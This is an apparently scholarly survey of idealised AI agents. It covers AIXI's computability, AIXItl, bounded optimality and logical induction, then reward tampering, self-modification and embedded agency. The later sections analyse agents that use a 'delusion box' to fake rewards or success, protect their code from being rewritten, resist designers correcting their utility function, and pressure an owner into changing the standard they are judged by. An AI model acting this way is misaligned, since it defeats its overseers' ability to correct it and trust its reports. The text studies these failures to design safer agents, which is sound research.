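AIXI is not at level 1, whatever universal machine defines its prior. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's policy. A programmer could then write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and gives a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight in AIXI's prior, say one in a million. While AIXI follows its own policy, it receives only zeros, and by the on-policy guarantee its estimate of future reward converges to the true value of 0. At some point the estimate drops below one in a million.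 But deviating has an expected value of at least one in a million, because this environment would then give the maximum reward forever. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program calculates its policy.

Two features of the definition push AIXI higher up the hierarchy. One is the need to break ties. Establishing that two actions have exactly the same value is harder than finding the better of two unequal ones, because a program that keeps refining its estimates may switch between tied actions forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small tolerance ε of the best does not have to detect ties, and this lowers its level by one. The tolerance can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little value.

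The other feature is the infinite horizon, which causes trouble because some environments under the universal prior stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition of the infinite-horizon agent counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second action and gets 0.01 instead of 1. Leike and Hutter's revised definition corrects this mistake by counting every reward the agent receives, even if the environment then ends, and it also lowers the level by one.

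| | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Known environment that never ends | level 2 | level 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | level 3 | level 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | level 4 | level 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised definition | level 3 | level 2 |

These levels are upper bounds, and some versions might belong to lower levels. For the original infinite-horizon definition, however, Leike and Hutter construct universal machines on which even near-optimal behaviour is not limit-computable. This corrects Hutter's earlier statement that a program's guesses eventually settle on AIXI's exact action. With the revised definition, the guesses do settle for the near-optimal agent on every universal machine.

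The top row of the table shows that a program with enough time can compute near-optimal behaviour if the designer knows the environment. With AIXI's prior, the bounds in the table guarantee only a guess of unknown quality. Hutter wanted an agent with a definite time limit and a guarantee that holds within that limit.

### AIXItl: choosing the program with the best proven claim

Hutter's first attempt at a bounded agent kept AIXI's formula but averaged only over environment programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. It planned by exhaustive search. This takes about 2^l times as long as exhaustive search in a single known environment, and the agent is competitive only with other agents that plan by exhaustive search. Hutter points out that this is of no practical interest. In chess, a program that searches every continuation in a reasonable time plays very poorly.

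AIXItl searches directly for a good agent program. The candidates can use any method, including learned rules or shortcuts. In each cycle, a candidate p outputs an action and a number w, its estimate of the reward it would collect from then on if it stayed in control. AIXItl carries out the action of the candidate with the highest w.

A program could win this contest by claiming a million every time. Hutter therefore admits only valid approximations, which are programs that never overrate themselves. Formally, p is a valid approximation if

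w_k ≤ V_k(p) in every cycle k and after every possible history,

where V_k(p) is the reward that p can expect from cycle k onwards under the universal prior.

V_k(p) is uncomputable, so AIXItl relies on proofs that the value a program reports for itself never exceeds V_k(p). For some programs the proof is easy. The universal prior is a sum over environment programs, so if rewards are never negative, part of the sum cannot exceed the whole. A program that works through this sum for i steps and then reports the total so far therefore never reports too high a value. As i grows, the values reported by such programs come arbitrarily close to the highest possible value.

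AIXItl has three settings: the maximum program length l, the maximum running time t per cycle, and the maximum proof length l_P. It works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, generate every binary string of length l_P and read each one as a proof in a fixed formal system.
2. Keep each program p for which one of these strings really proves that p is a valid approximation.
3. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
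4. Put a timer on the rest. If a program gives no output within t steps in some cycle, set its claim for that cycle to 0 and its action to anything.
5. In each cycle, run all the surviving programs on the actual history, including actions that other programs chose.
6. Carry out the action with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 5.

For example, suppose program A recommends left with a proven claim of 5, and program B recommends right with a proven claim of 7. Program C would earn 9 by going left, but the highest claim it can justify in the time allowed is 4. AIXItl goes right because program B has the highest proven claim. A program D that claims 100 without a proof that its claims are valid would have been eliminated during set-up.

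Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that has length at most l, running time at most t and a proof of validity of length at most l_P. "Effectively" means that programs are compared by the rewards they claim, so one program ranks equal to or above another if its claimed reward is at least as high after every history. The theorem follows almost directly from the construction, because AIXItl always adopts the highest claim among its candidates. It does not establish that AIXItl earns more reward than every program of the same size and speed. In the example, program C would earn more than program B, but AIXItl follows B.

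Set-up takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, because there are 2^(l_P) strings to check and each check takes about l_P² steps. Each later cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. With l = 40 and t = 10^6, this is about 10^18 steps per cycle, which would take about 35 years on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. Forty bits are only five bytes, which is hardly enough for an interesting program. For programs of 1,000 bytes, the factor 2^l is about 10^2408.

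Set-up usually takes longer, because a proof about a program has to contain the program and is normally much longer than it. With the proof-length limit l_P set to 200, set-up takes about 6 × 10^64 steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need more than 10^29 times the age of the universe to finish. AIXItl's own program is very short, since it has to store little apart from its three settings.

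The time limit t therefore applies to the candidates, not to AIXItl itself. The environment still waits while AIXItl runs every candidate, as it does for AIXI.

Hutter uses codebreaking to show that AIXI's definition ignores computing time, which AIXItl takes into account. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. The decryption rule has a very short description (find the factors, then apply a simple formula), so AIXI needs very little experience to learn it. AIXI then decrypts messages at once, although no known method finds the factors in a practical time. AIXItl can break the code only if it has an impractically long set-up period in which to find them.

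### The limits of proof

Apart from the computation it requires, Hutter lists several weaknesses of AIXItl. It outperforms only programs that can justify their actions. A program may find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to show how good they are. Hutter doubts that very capable programs could choose well without any internal justification, but he accepts that they may be unable to turn that justification into a proven estimate of reward. Some programs may also be valid approximations but have no proof of this, or only proofs longer than l_P.

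Another weakness is that control can pass from one program to another in the middle of a plan. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from a player with a different strategy, which is usually much harder than starting a new game. The validity condition does not prevent these handovers, because it forbids a program from overestimating its expected reward but lets it underestimate by any amount. A program can gain control with an estimate of 7 and lose it in the next cycle with an estimate of 0, even though its plan is going well.

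Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, presents a more basic problem. Whether a claim is valid depends on the universal prior, and therefore on the choice of universal machine. The Gödel prior comes from a machine built so that a given formal system cannot prove anything useful about its programs' outputs with proofs of the permitted length. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. With this prior, the only claim that can be proved valid for a candidate is zero. All the candidates therefore tie, so AIXItl has no basis for preferring one action to another and in effect stops acting.

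The dogmatic prior deters AIXI from departing from a policy, whereas the Gödel prior leaves AIXItl unable to prove anything about its prospects, even when a good policy would be easy to find by trial and error. Raising the limit l_P may solve the problem for one machine, but another machine can recreate it at the new limit. Both priors are artificial, and nobody has suggested that a sensible designer would choose the Gödel prior by accident. It still shows that AIXItl's guarantee is worthless without the proofs it depends on.

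Hutter says he has reduced the problem of AI to a computational one. He describes AIXItl's procedure as a crude version of how people consider several actions, estimate the consequences of each and choose the best. In his view, it needs more computing time than human thought but produces output that is no worse. That seems too generous, because people also act on good evidence that they cannot turn into a proof. Researchers who wanted a working program gave up the proofs. Monte Carlo AIXI, for example, estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures.

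### Bounded optimality: choosing the program instead of the action

Russell and Subramanian begin by criticizing AI theory for mostly studying programs that eventually return the action that would have been best when they started calculating. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. A second program could decide which calculations are worth doing, but it would also take time, and choosing the best calculation is often harder than the original problem.

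Their solution is to evaluate whole programs by the results they produce. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in an environment from **E**. A bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, **E**) over all programs l in L_M.

The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so any delay affects V directly and the definition needs no separate penalty for computation. The definition also compares only programs that the machine can run, so it never requires the impossible.

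Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is 2^26 bits, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since the number is finite, at least one program has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters. A program that searches every continuation to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but lose on time before playing one.

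The simplest model shows how a crude decision procedure can outperform a better one. An agent has several decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from the action it recommends. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. If no procedure has finished by then, the agent receives no reward.

| Procedure | Running time | Quality | Chance of finishing | Expected reward if run alone |
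|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Good | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The medium procedure scores higher than the good one even though it gives worse answers. It would also beat an exact procedure with a quality of 1 that took 8 seconds, which would score only 0.20 because it would finish one time in five. The ranking depends on the deadline, and the exact procedure would be best if the agent always had exactly ten seconds.

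An agent can also run several procedures in a row and use the best answer it has when the deadline arrives. Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that provably find the best sequence for such agents. They tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. The candidates were 40 neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% with no additional hardware. The advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly, because a sequence always has an early answer available.

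Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so a slightly faster processor may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The definition ignores constant factors in speed, much as complexity theory does when it classifies algorithms.

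Under the looser standard, designers can build a program without knowing the deadline. The program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8, … seconds in turn and keeps the best answer so far. If the true deadline is T, the first attempt designed for at least T seconds takes less than 2T, and all the earlier attempts combined take less than 2T. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes that attempt in time, whatever T is. The paper proves that this construction also works for uncertain deadlines if the program receives a signal when time is up.

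These agents face a series of separate decisions and choose from a fixed stock of procedures, and their designers know how likely each deadline is. Russell and Subramanian also show that an agent can get close to the optimum when a learning algorithm supplies the procedures and estimates their quality, but the learning happens outside the agent. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

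The definition of bounded optimality also leaves out the time the designer spends beforehand searching for the best program. AIXItl does this search itself, and the computing time it needs is known and extremely large. Leaving out the designer's search time is reasonable if the machine will run for years in a stable environment. If the environment changes faster than the designer can search, the best program may be out of date by the time the designer finds it.

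Bounded optimality has a further drawback for the study of AI safety. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's method derives an agent's behaviour from its decision rule, but a bounded-optimal program need not have a readable one. The utility function is the designer's, and Russell and Subramanian do not require the program to represent it. They expect the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane". Such a program scores at least as well as any other on a given machine in given environments, but we can infer little from this about its behaviour in other environments.

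### Logical uncertainty

The decimal digits of π follow from its definition, but nobody has calculated the one in position 10^100. A sensible person would give it a 10% chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this estimate. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, so anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of all their consequences. The probability that the digit is a 7 must then be either 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which.

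Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Every agent with limited computing time faces it. A chess player who knows the rules has all the information needed to determine who wins from a given position, but still has to estimate the chances. Philosophers of science discussed logical uncertainty long before AI safety researchers did. Daniel Garber, for example, published an essay in 1983 on the assumption of "logical omniscience" in Bayesian theories of confirmation.

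AIXItl cannot express how likely an unproven claim is to be valid. It discards a program whose claims are almost certainly valid but lack a proof, just as it discards one whose claims are obviously false. Bounded optimality allows programs to guess but offers no standard for judging whether a guess is reasonable. Logical induction is an attempt to provide that standard.

### Logical induction: prices that no trader can exploit

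Garrabrant and his colleagues compare a reasoner to a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each share, and that price serves as the sentence's probability. A theorem prover also derives and publishes more consequences of a set of axioms each day.

Logical induction values a trader's shares in every "world" that remains possible. A world labels each sentence true or false in a way that is consistent with the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not" and with everything proved so far. For example, once the prover has shown that P and Q are not both true, a share of P and a share of Q are together worth at most 1 dollar. A share of P and a share of "not P" are together worth exactly 1 dollar in every world, even if nobody ever settles P. If the market instead paid out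 only when the prover proved a sentence, prices would measure provability, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out. A sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute would then be worth nothing, and so would its negation.

A trader is a program that buys and sells each day based on the market's prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if, across all the worlds not yet ruled out on each day, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

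Suppose the market keeps pricing P at $0.50 and "not P" at $0.40. Every day, a trader can buy one share of each for a total of $0.90. The pair is worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader gains $0.10 a day without risk, and its total gains grow without bound. The criterion rules this out, so the prices of P and "not P" must add up to $1 in the limit, even though the criterion does not mention the laws of probability.

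The same reasoning shows how the market comes to price theorems highly before the prover proves them. Take a program that always halts but runs for an extremely long time, and let the sentence for day n be "this program halts on input n". Every such sentence is a theorem, but its proof may be far too long for the prover to have found by day n. If the market kept pricing these sentences below 0.9, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 0.10, and buy another. It would never have more than 0.90 at risk, and its total gains would be unlimited. The price of each day's sentence must therefore approach 1 as n grows, long before anyone can check that case.

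The main theorem is that a computable market meets the criterion. The algorithm adds traders over time, gives each a budget to limit its losses, and combines them into a single trader. Each day, it looks for prices at which the combined trader's trades that day can gain almost nothing in any world. If the combined trader would buy a share, the algorithm raises the price until the trader stops buying or the price reaches 1, where a buyer cannot make a profit. Suitable prices always exist because traders must respond continuously to changes in price.

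### What holds in the limit, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one criterion. The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent assignment of probabilities in which theorems have probability 1, sentences that the axioms refute have probability 0, and undecided sentences lie strictly in between. If a sequence of digits has no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, the market eventually prices each possible value of a digit at about 10%, which is the sensible answer for the digits of π.

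*Logical Induction* thus provides a standard for good guessing about mathematics that some program can meet. Its weakness is that nearly all of its guarantees concern the limit. A trader can make only a bounded profit in a finite number of days, so changing the prices on finitely many days cannot make a market that meets the criterion fail it. The criterion therefore does not guarantee good prices on any particular day. A market could price "2 + 2 = 5" at 0.99 for the first million days, then switch to good prices, and still meet the criterion.

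We also cannot calculate how long to wait. If a program could compute, for each sentence, a day after which its price stays within 0.1 of the limit, we could separate theorems from refutable sentences by checking after that day whether the price was near 1 or near 0. Logicians have proved that no program can separate them for all the sentences of arithmetic, so no program can compute such a day for every sentence. Useful bounds might exist for narrower classes of sentences, but the criterion alone does not provide them.

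The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. It has to go through the ways of labelling the relevant sentences true or false, and k sentences can have up to 2^k labellings. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a proof that the criterion can be met, much as Hutter's agents show that certain goals are achievable in principle.

### What each account leaves out

A logical inductor sets prices but does not choose actions, so an agent that used one would need a separate decision rule. That rule would have to compare actions, including ones the agent will not take, and traders never find out what would have happened after those. The logical induction criterion also sets no deadline for prices to become accurate, so the mail sorter may get an accurate price only after the next letter has arrived, when it is too late to use.

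Russell and Subramanian handle deadlines directly, but only for environments whose probabilities the designer already knows. AIXI uses a universal prior because designers usually don't know these probabilities. One could instead define a bounded-optimal program for that prior, weighting every computable environment as AIXI does. The best program would then depend on the choice of universal machine as well as on the machine that runs the program, and its score would again be uncomputable.

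AIXItl stays closest to AIXI because it keeps the universal prior and chooses actions. It still selects for expected reward, regardless of how the winning program obtains it. Arguments about AIXI that depend only on the pursuit of reward therefore probably also apply to AIXItl, as long as some candidate program can find the relevant strategy and justify it by proof. They apply to a bounded-optimal program only where the strategy raises its score in the environments for which the designer chose that program.

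All of these accounts place the computer outside the environment. AIXItl's candidates, Russell and Subramanian's programs and Garrabrant's traders can run out of time, but nothing in the environment can rewrite their code, switch them off or alter the channel that delivers their rewards.

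## Reward tampering, self-modification and agents inside their environment

In a real machine, AIXI's rewards would arrive through hardware and software that a capable agent might learn to interfere with. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out which of four variants of AIXI would do so. They presented their results as arguments rather than rigorous theorems, and included proofs where they could find them.

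### The delusion box

A delusion box is any device that lets an agent change its percepts before it receives them. Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, where the intended task takes place, and a box that sits between the inner environment and the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box. The box runs this program on the observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged.

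The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a box as likely to exist as the argument requires. All four agents plan as AIXI does, and differ only in what gives them utility and how they weight the future.

| Agent | Source of utility | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in each percept | yes |
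| Goal-seeking | observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | each correct prediction of the next observation | yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible environments as it can | no |

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, which assumes the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly at a lower p. This threshold is about 0.67 for r = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r = 0.9.

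The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, and each cycle of delay halves the value. Suppose the honest route to the goal takes ten cycles, but a series of three faked observations would also count as success. If faking works with probability p, it is worth at least p × 2^−3, while the honest route is worth at most 2^−10. The agent therefore fakes success once p exceeds 2^−7, which is less than 1%.

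The prediction-seeking agent can make the box show the same observation forever, which the agent can predict perfectly. The agent also makes fewer errors learning that there is a box than learning everything about the environment that contains it. Once the agent considers a box more likely than not, it shuts out the real observations, because it might fail to predict them.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference. It tries to minimise the total prior weight of the environments that will still be consistent with its history at some distant future cycle. Suppose ten environments are consistent with its history so far, each with a weight of 0.01, and all contain a box. If the agent uses the box to write its own observations, it learns nothing from them and the total stays at 0.1. Experiments in the inner environment could eliminate nine of the ten and reduce the total to 0.01.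 Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows the consequences of its actions, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument is persuasive only on the question of self-deception. The agent's utility function gives no weight to what people want, so the agent has no reason to avoid an informative experiment that harms them.

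### Does a tampering agent endanger itself?

The *Delusion Box* entry on the discussion forum LessWrong credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Hutter had suggested that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, because doing so would be like taking a dangerous drug, and the agent might die early and collect little reward in the long run.

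Hutter's answer assumes that tampering is dangerous to the agent, but the delusion box does not harm the agent that uses it. The reward-seeking agent can still observe its environment, because it can alter the reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which Hutter co-wrote, accepts that AIXI eventually hijacks its reward.

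Ring and Orseau also examine an agent that can die because the inner environment stores its code and can rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code. In the simplest case, the code is either the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box show zero. A reward-seeking agent with a box then gets 1 in every cycle while its code is intact, and 0 otherwise. An agent whose only goal is to preserve its code gets the same payoffs, so the two have the same optimal behaviour.

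Hutter was therefore right that a far-sighted agent would take the danger of death seriously. But this concern makes the agent protect itself while it tampers, and if people could rewrite its code, it would have a reason to stop them. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must watch the world to stay safe, but watching would cause prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent might try to use the box safely by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but only so that it can keep learning.

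### Judging the world instead of the signal

Two proposals from the same period try to remove the incentive to tamper by changing what the agent evaluates. Daniel Dewey introduced value learning in *Learning What to Value* (2011), which argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. His agent is instead uncertain which utility function it should maximise, and learns about this from its history of actions and observations. It gives an action a the score

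the sum of P(h | a) × P(U | h) × U(h) over all possible futures h and utility functions U.

P(h | a) is the probability of the future h if the agent takes the action a, and P(U | h) is the weight that the utility function U would have after that future. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that delivers a sandwich either to its owner's home or to the office. Suppose each is equally likely to be the right place, and a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to one of them has an expected value of 0.5. Asking first reduces the value of a correct delivery by 0.1 but tells the drone where to go, so the expected value is 0.9 and the drone asks.

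This agent can disregard faked evidence because its history also contains its own actions. If the drone wrote the message "deliver to my home", the message is not evidence of where the owner is. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) identifies this ability to take actions into account as the main advantage of utility functions over rewards.

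The protection depends on the learning rule. Suppose an office delivery is worth only 0.6 because the sandwich arrives cold, and the rule treats the owner's last statement as the correct value. The drone then gains by pressuring its owner to say "home", because this changes the standard its delivery will be judged by. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out the conditions under which some types of agents have this incentive and describes an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

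Under Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions (2012), an agent first uses its observations to build a model of the environment, then calculates utility from the state of the environment in that model. If its goal is a clean room, programming the delusion box to show one gains the agent no utility, because the room in its model is still dirty. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model, but an agent without one would make simpler mistakes, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol.

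Even if the agent will learn an accurate model, the designer has to define utility in terms of that model before the agent has learned it, without knowing which part will represent the room. Hibbard's later paper *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* describes agents that learn models of how they calculate future value, and proposes a way for them to avoid corrupting the source of their rewards.

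### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent could also change itself instead of its percepts. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because its future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still pursue it.

In a companion paper to their work on the delusion box, Orseau and Ring let agents rewrite their own code and offered them a bargain called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get more reward than it could in any other way, but must rewrite itself so that it can only take a default action afterwards. A utility maximiser accepts, and if it was mistaken about the reward, it cannot recover because it can no longer choose a better action.

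Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and found exceptions to it. In their model, each action consists of an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next cycle. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, since any modification is available at any time. They compare three ways of calculating the value of an action:

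- A hedonistic agent judges each future cycle by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, and predicts its later actions as if its present policy would stay in control.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that a modified version of itself will act differently.

Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it expects an average utility of 0.5 per cycle from normal play and discounts the future by γ = 0.9. After the change, it would have no reason to play well, and its moves would be worth only 0.1 per cycle under the original utility function.

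| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of replacing the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, because 10 is the highest total it could get. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for its current move and 0.9 for all the poor play that would follow, so it refuses.

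Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. A successor that would act worse after some possible percept would lower the agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent would not select it. The same reasoning applies to the successor. Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, but only for histories the agent can reach.

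The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do and that modifications do not affect its percepts directly. It also does not rule out the use of a delusion box. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins.

Goal preservation is also dangerous if the original goal is wrong, because a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If value learning works by replacing one utility function with another, the agent will want to remove its ability to learn. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore if exploration lowers its expected utility.

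### The anvil problem

Agents designed as if their actions could never affect themselves are typically ignorant in Everitt and colleagues' sense. AIXI is designed this way, and it plans as if it will choose all its later actions by the same formula. It can predict that its percepts will stop or that a machine in the room will break, but it cannot represent the fact that this machine computes its choices. The anvil problem is the worry that AIXI would therefore drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

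One precaution is to give the agent a low reward whenever its hardware is at risk, which would work like pain. People long believed that their minds were separate from their bodies, but they still avoided injury because pain warned them, and people who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly.

Another response changes how AIXI treats its own past. Ordinary AIXI takes the record of its actions as given. If somebody interferes with its computer and makes it act badly, it reacts like a video game player whose clumsy friend briefly took the controls. The modified agent ignores that record and uses only its percepts to recalculate what AIXI would have done in each past cycle. Engineers interfere harmlessly with its computer while it watches its robot arm through a camera. When the arm moves left but the recalculated action was to move right, the agent can learn what caused the difference. It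 can then infer that an anvil dropped on its computer would make the difference permanent and probably end its rewards.

A proof supports this by showing that the modified agent receives the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that sometimes changed its actions after it had chosen them. The modified agent therefore deals with any computable interference as well as AIXI could. The proof assumes that the agent calculates AIXI's choices exactly, but a real machine could only approximate them. Engineers would also have to let the agent learn from harmless interference before it had the means to destroy its own hardware.

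An opposite worry is that AIXI would learn enough physics to explain its own output, conclude that its choices have no effect and behave erratically. This seems less serious. AIXI's hypotheses are given its actions as input, so a program that also had to derive them from physics would be longer and have less weight. Even if AIXI gave some weight to the hypothesis that its choices have no effect, every action would have the same value under that hypothesis, so AIXI's choice would depend on the other hypotheses.

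### A bargainer who reads the code

A simple trading game causes a different kind of failure. A robot called Rob carries goods worth $1, and another, Omega, carries goods worth $100. Omega will drop its goods for Rob if Rob drops its own at the same time, but it first checks that eight registers in Rob's computer contain a short program that will clearly drop the goods and then wait. A fixed program written for this purpose gets the $100.

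AIXItl never wins if it runs on Rob's computer, however many times it plays, because it controls only its output register and Omega also inspects registers that AIXItl cannot change. An AIXItl outside the game could write the winning program for Rob, so the failure comes from where AIXItl runs. The example uses AIXItl because AIXI has no code to inspect.

AIXItl can also do badly against an opponent that doesn't read its code. In a variant of the game, Rob and Omega get 2 each if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but only after a long calculation to work out how. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega measures the temperature of Rob's computer and defects whenever it rises. A sensible agent would avoid hard thinking and take the 2. AIXItl cannot do this, because it runs through its entire stock of programs in every cycle.

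People might do no better in the first game. A patient whose doctor insisted on seeing a particular pattern in a brain scan could not rearrange individual neurons to produce it. Situations that reward the exact form of an agent's code, regardless of its behaviour, also seem rare. People can choose what to think about, though, and a designer could give AIXItl a similar ability by letting it select the computations of a second program. This might be enough for the temperature game if the selecting part produced little heat itself. But Hutter's theorem about AIXItl does not cover the combined system, and it is unclear what one could prove about that system.

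### Putting the agent inside the world

An alternative to repairing AIXI is to start with an agent that is part of its environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure of intelligence for such an agent. The environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits the time and space it can use. The measure combines Legg's universal measure of intelligence with Russell's bounded optimality. The designer chooses a program of limited length to place in the environment, which determines everything that happens afterward, including any changes to the program. The best program is the one with the highest expected utility over the environments the designer considers possible.

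Every effect of the program now counts toward its score, including the heat it produces and the impression its code makes on others. But, as with bounded optimality, we can infer little from the definition about how the best program would behave. One can object that the definition describes how to engineer a tool for a particular world, since the program's choices are only one of the things that affect its score.

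A program inside the world cannot rely on its memory, because the environment can alter it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study such agents and find environments in which only truly random behaviour is optimal. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider self-improving agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can prove that it meets some standard. A successor would act on whatever it proves, so the original agent needs to know that those proofs are reliable, but no consistent proof system of the usual kind can establish this about itself. An agent with too little power to reason about successors rejects obvious improvements, while one with too much reasons inconsistently and may approve obviously bad changes.

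Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant brought these problems together in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They contrast an agent that plays a video game from outside with one that lives in the world it is trying to change. The second agent has no clear boundary across which actions and percepts pass, and it is smaller than the world it has to model. It can think about itself and build successors, and its parts may work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant derive four research areas from this: how such an agent should make decisions, and how it can model a world that contains it, trust its successors, and keep its parts aligned with the whole. They do not offer a theory that solves all four.

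A theory of embedded agents may not be necessary. People reached their present abilities without one, and small changes to AIXI might be enough, such as the modified version that learns from interference. There may also be no single best embedded agent for a theory to describe. The case for small changes is stronger for the anvil problem, where a theorem supports it, than for self-improvement. AIXI is already ideal by its own standard, so it has no self-improvement to study.

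### Golden Handcuffs: a pessimistic AIXI with mentors

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps AIXI separate from its environment and tries to make the agent avoid dangerous actions, including harmful ways of getting reward. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number, so after a long run of good rewards the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new.

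The agent also has one or more mentors, which may be people or trusted programs. It normally follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior, but hands control to a mentor in two situations:

- If the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At random times, which become rarer, a randomly selected mentor takes over for a longer period, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

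New events lower the expected value because of the universal prior. For any event E that has not happened yet, the prior includes a program that behaves exactly like the ordinary environment until E occurs and then gives a reward of −L forever. No past observation can contradict this program, and it has substantial weight if E has a short description. If q is the probability of endless −L rewards once E has occurred, the agent's value is at most 1 − (L + 1) × q. With q = 0.001 and L = 100, this limit is about 0.9 and need not trigger a handover. With L = 2,000, it is −1.001, so a mentor takes over.

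The dogmatic prior relies on the same kind of threat. Ebtekar and Cohen use such a threat to make the agent cautious, and rely on the mentors to keep the agent from becoming too cautious to act.

Their safety theorem covers events that a program can detect from the history and the latest action. If the shortest such program has K bits and L is at least 2^(K + C), for a fixed constant C, the reward-maximising policy never triggers the event before a mentor does. This applies to a delusion box if a short program can detect its first use. The agent would still value the box's rewards, but the risk of −L would keep it from using the box before a mentor does. Mentors need to know a safe action when they take over, but they don't need to recognise every catastrophe.

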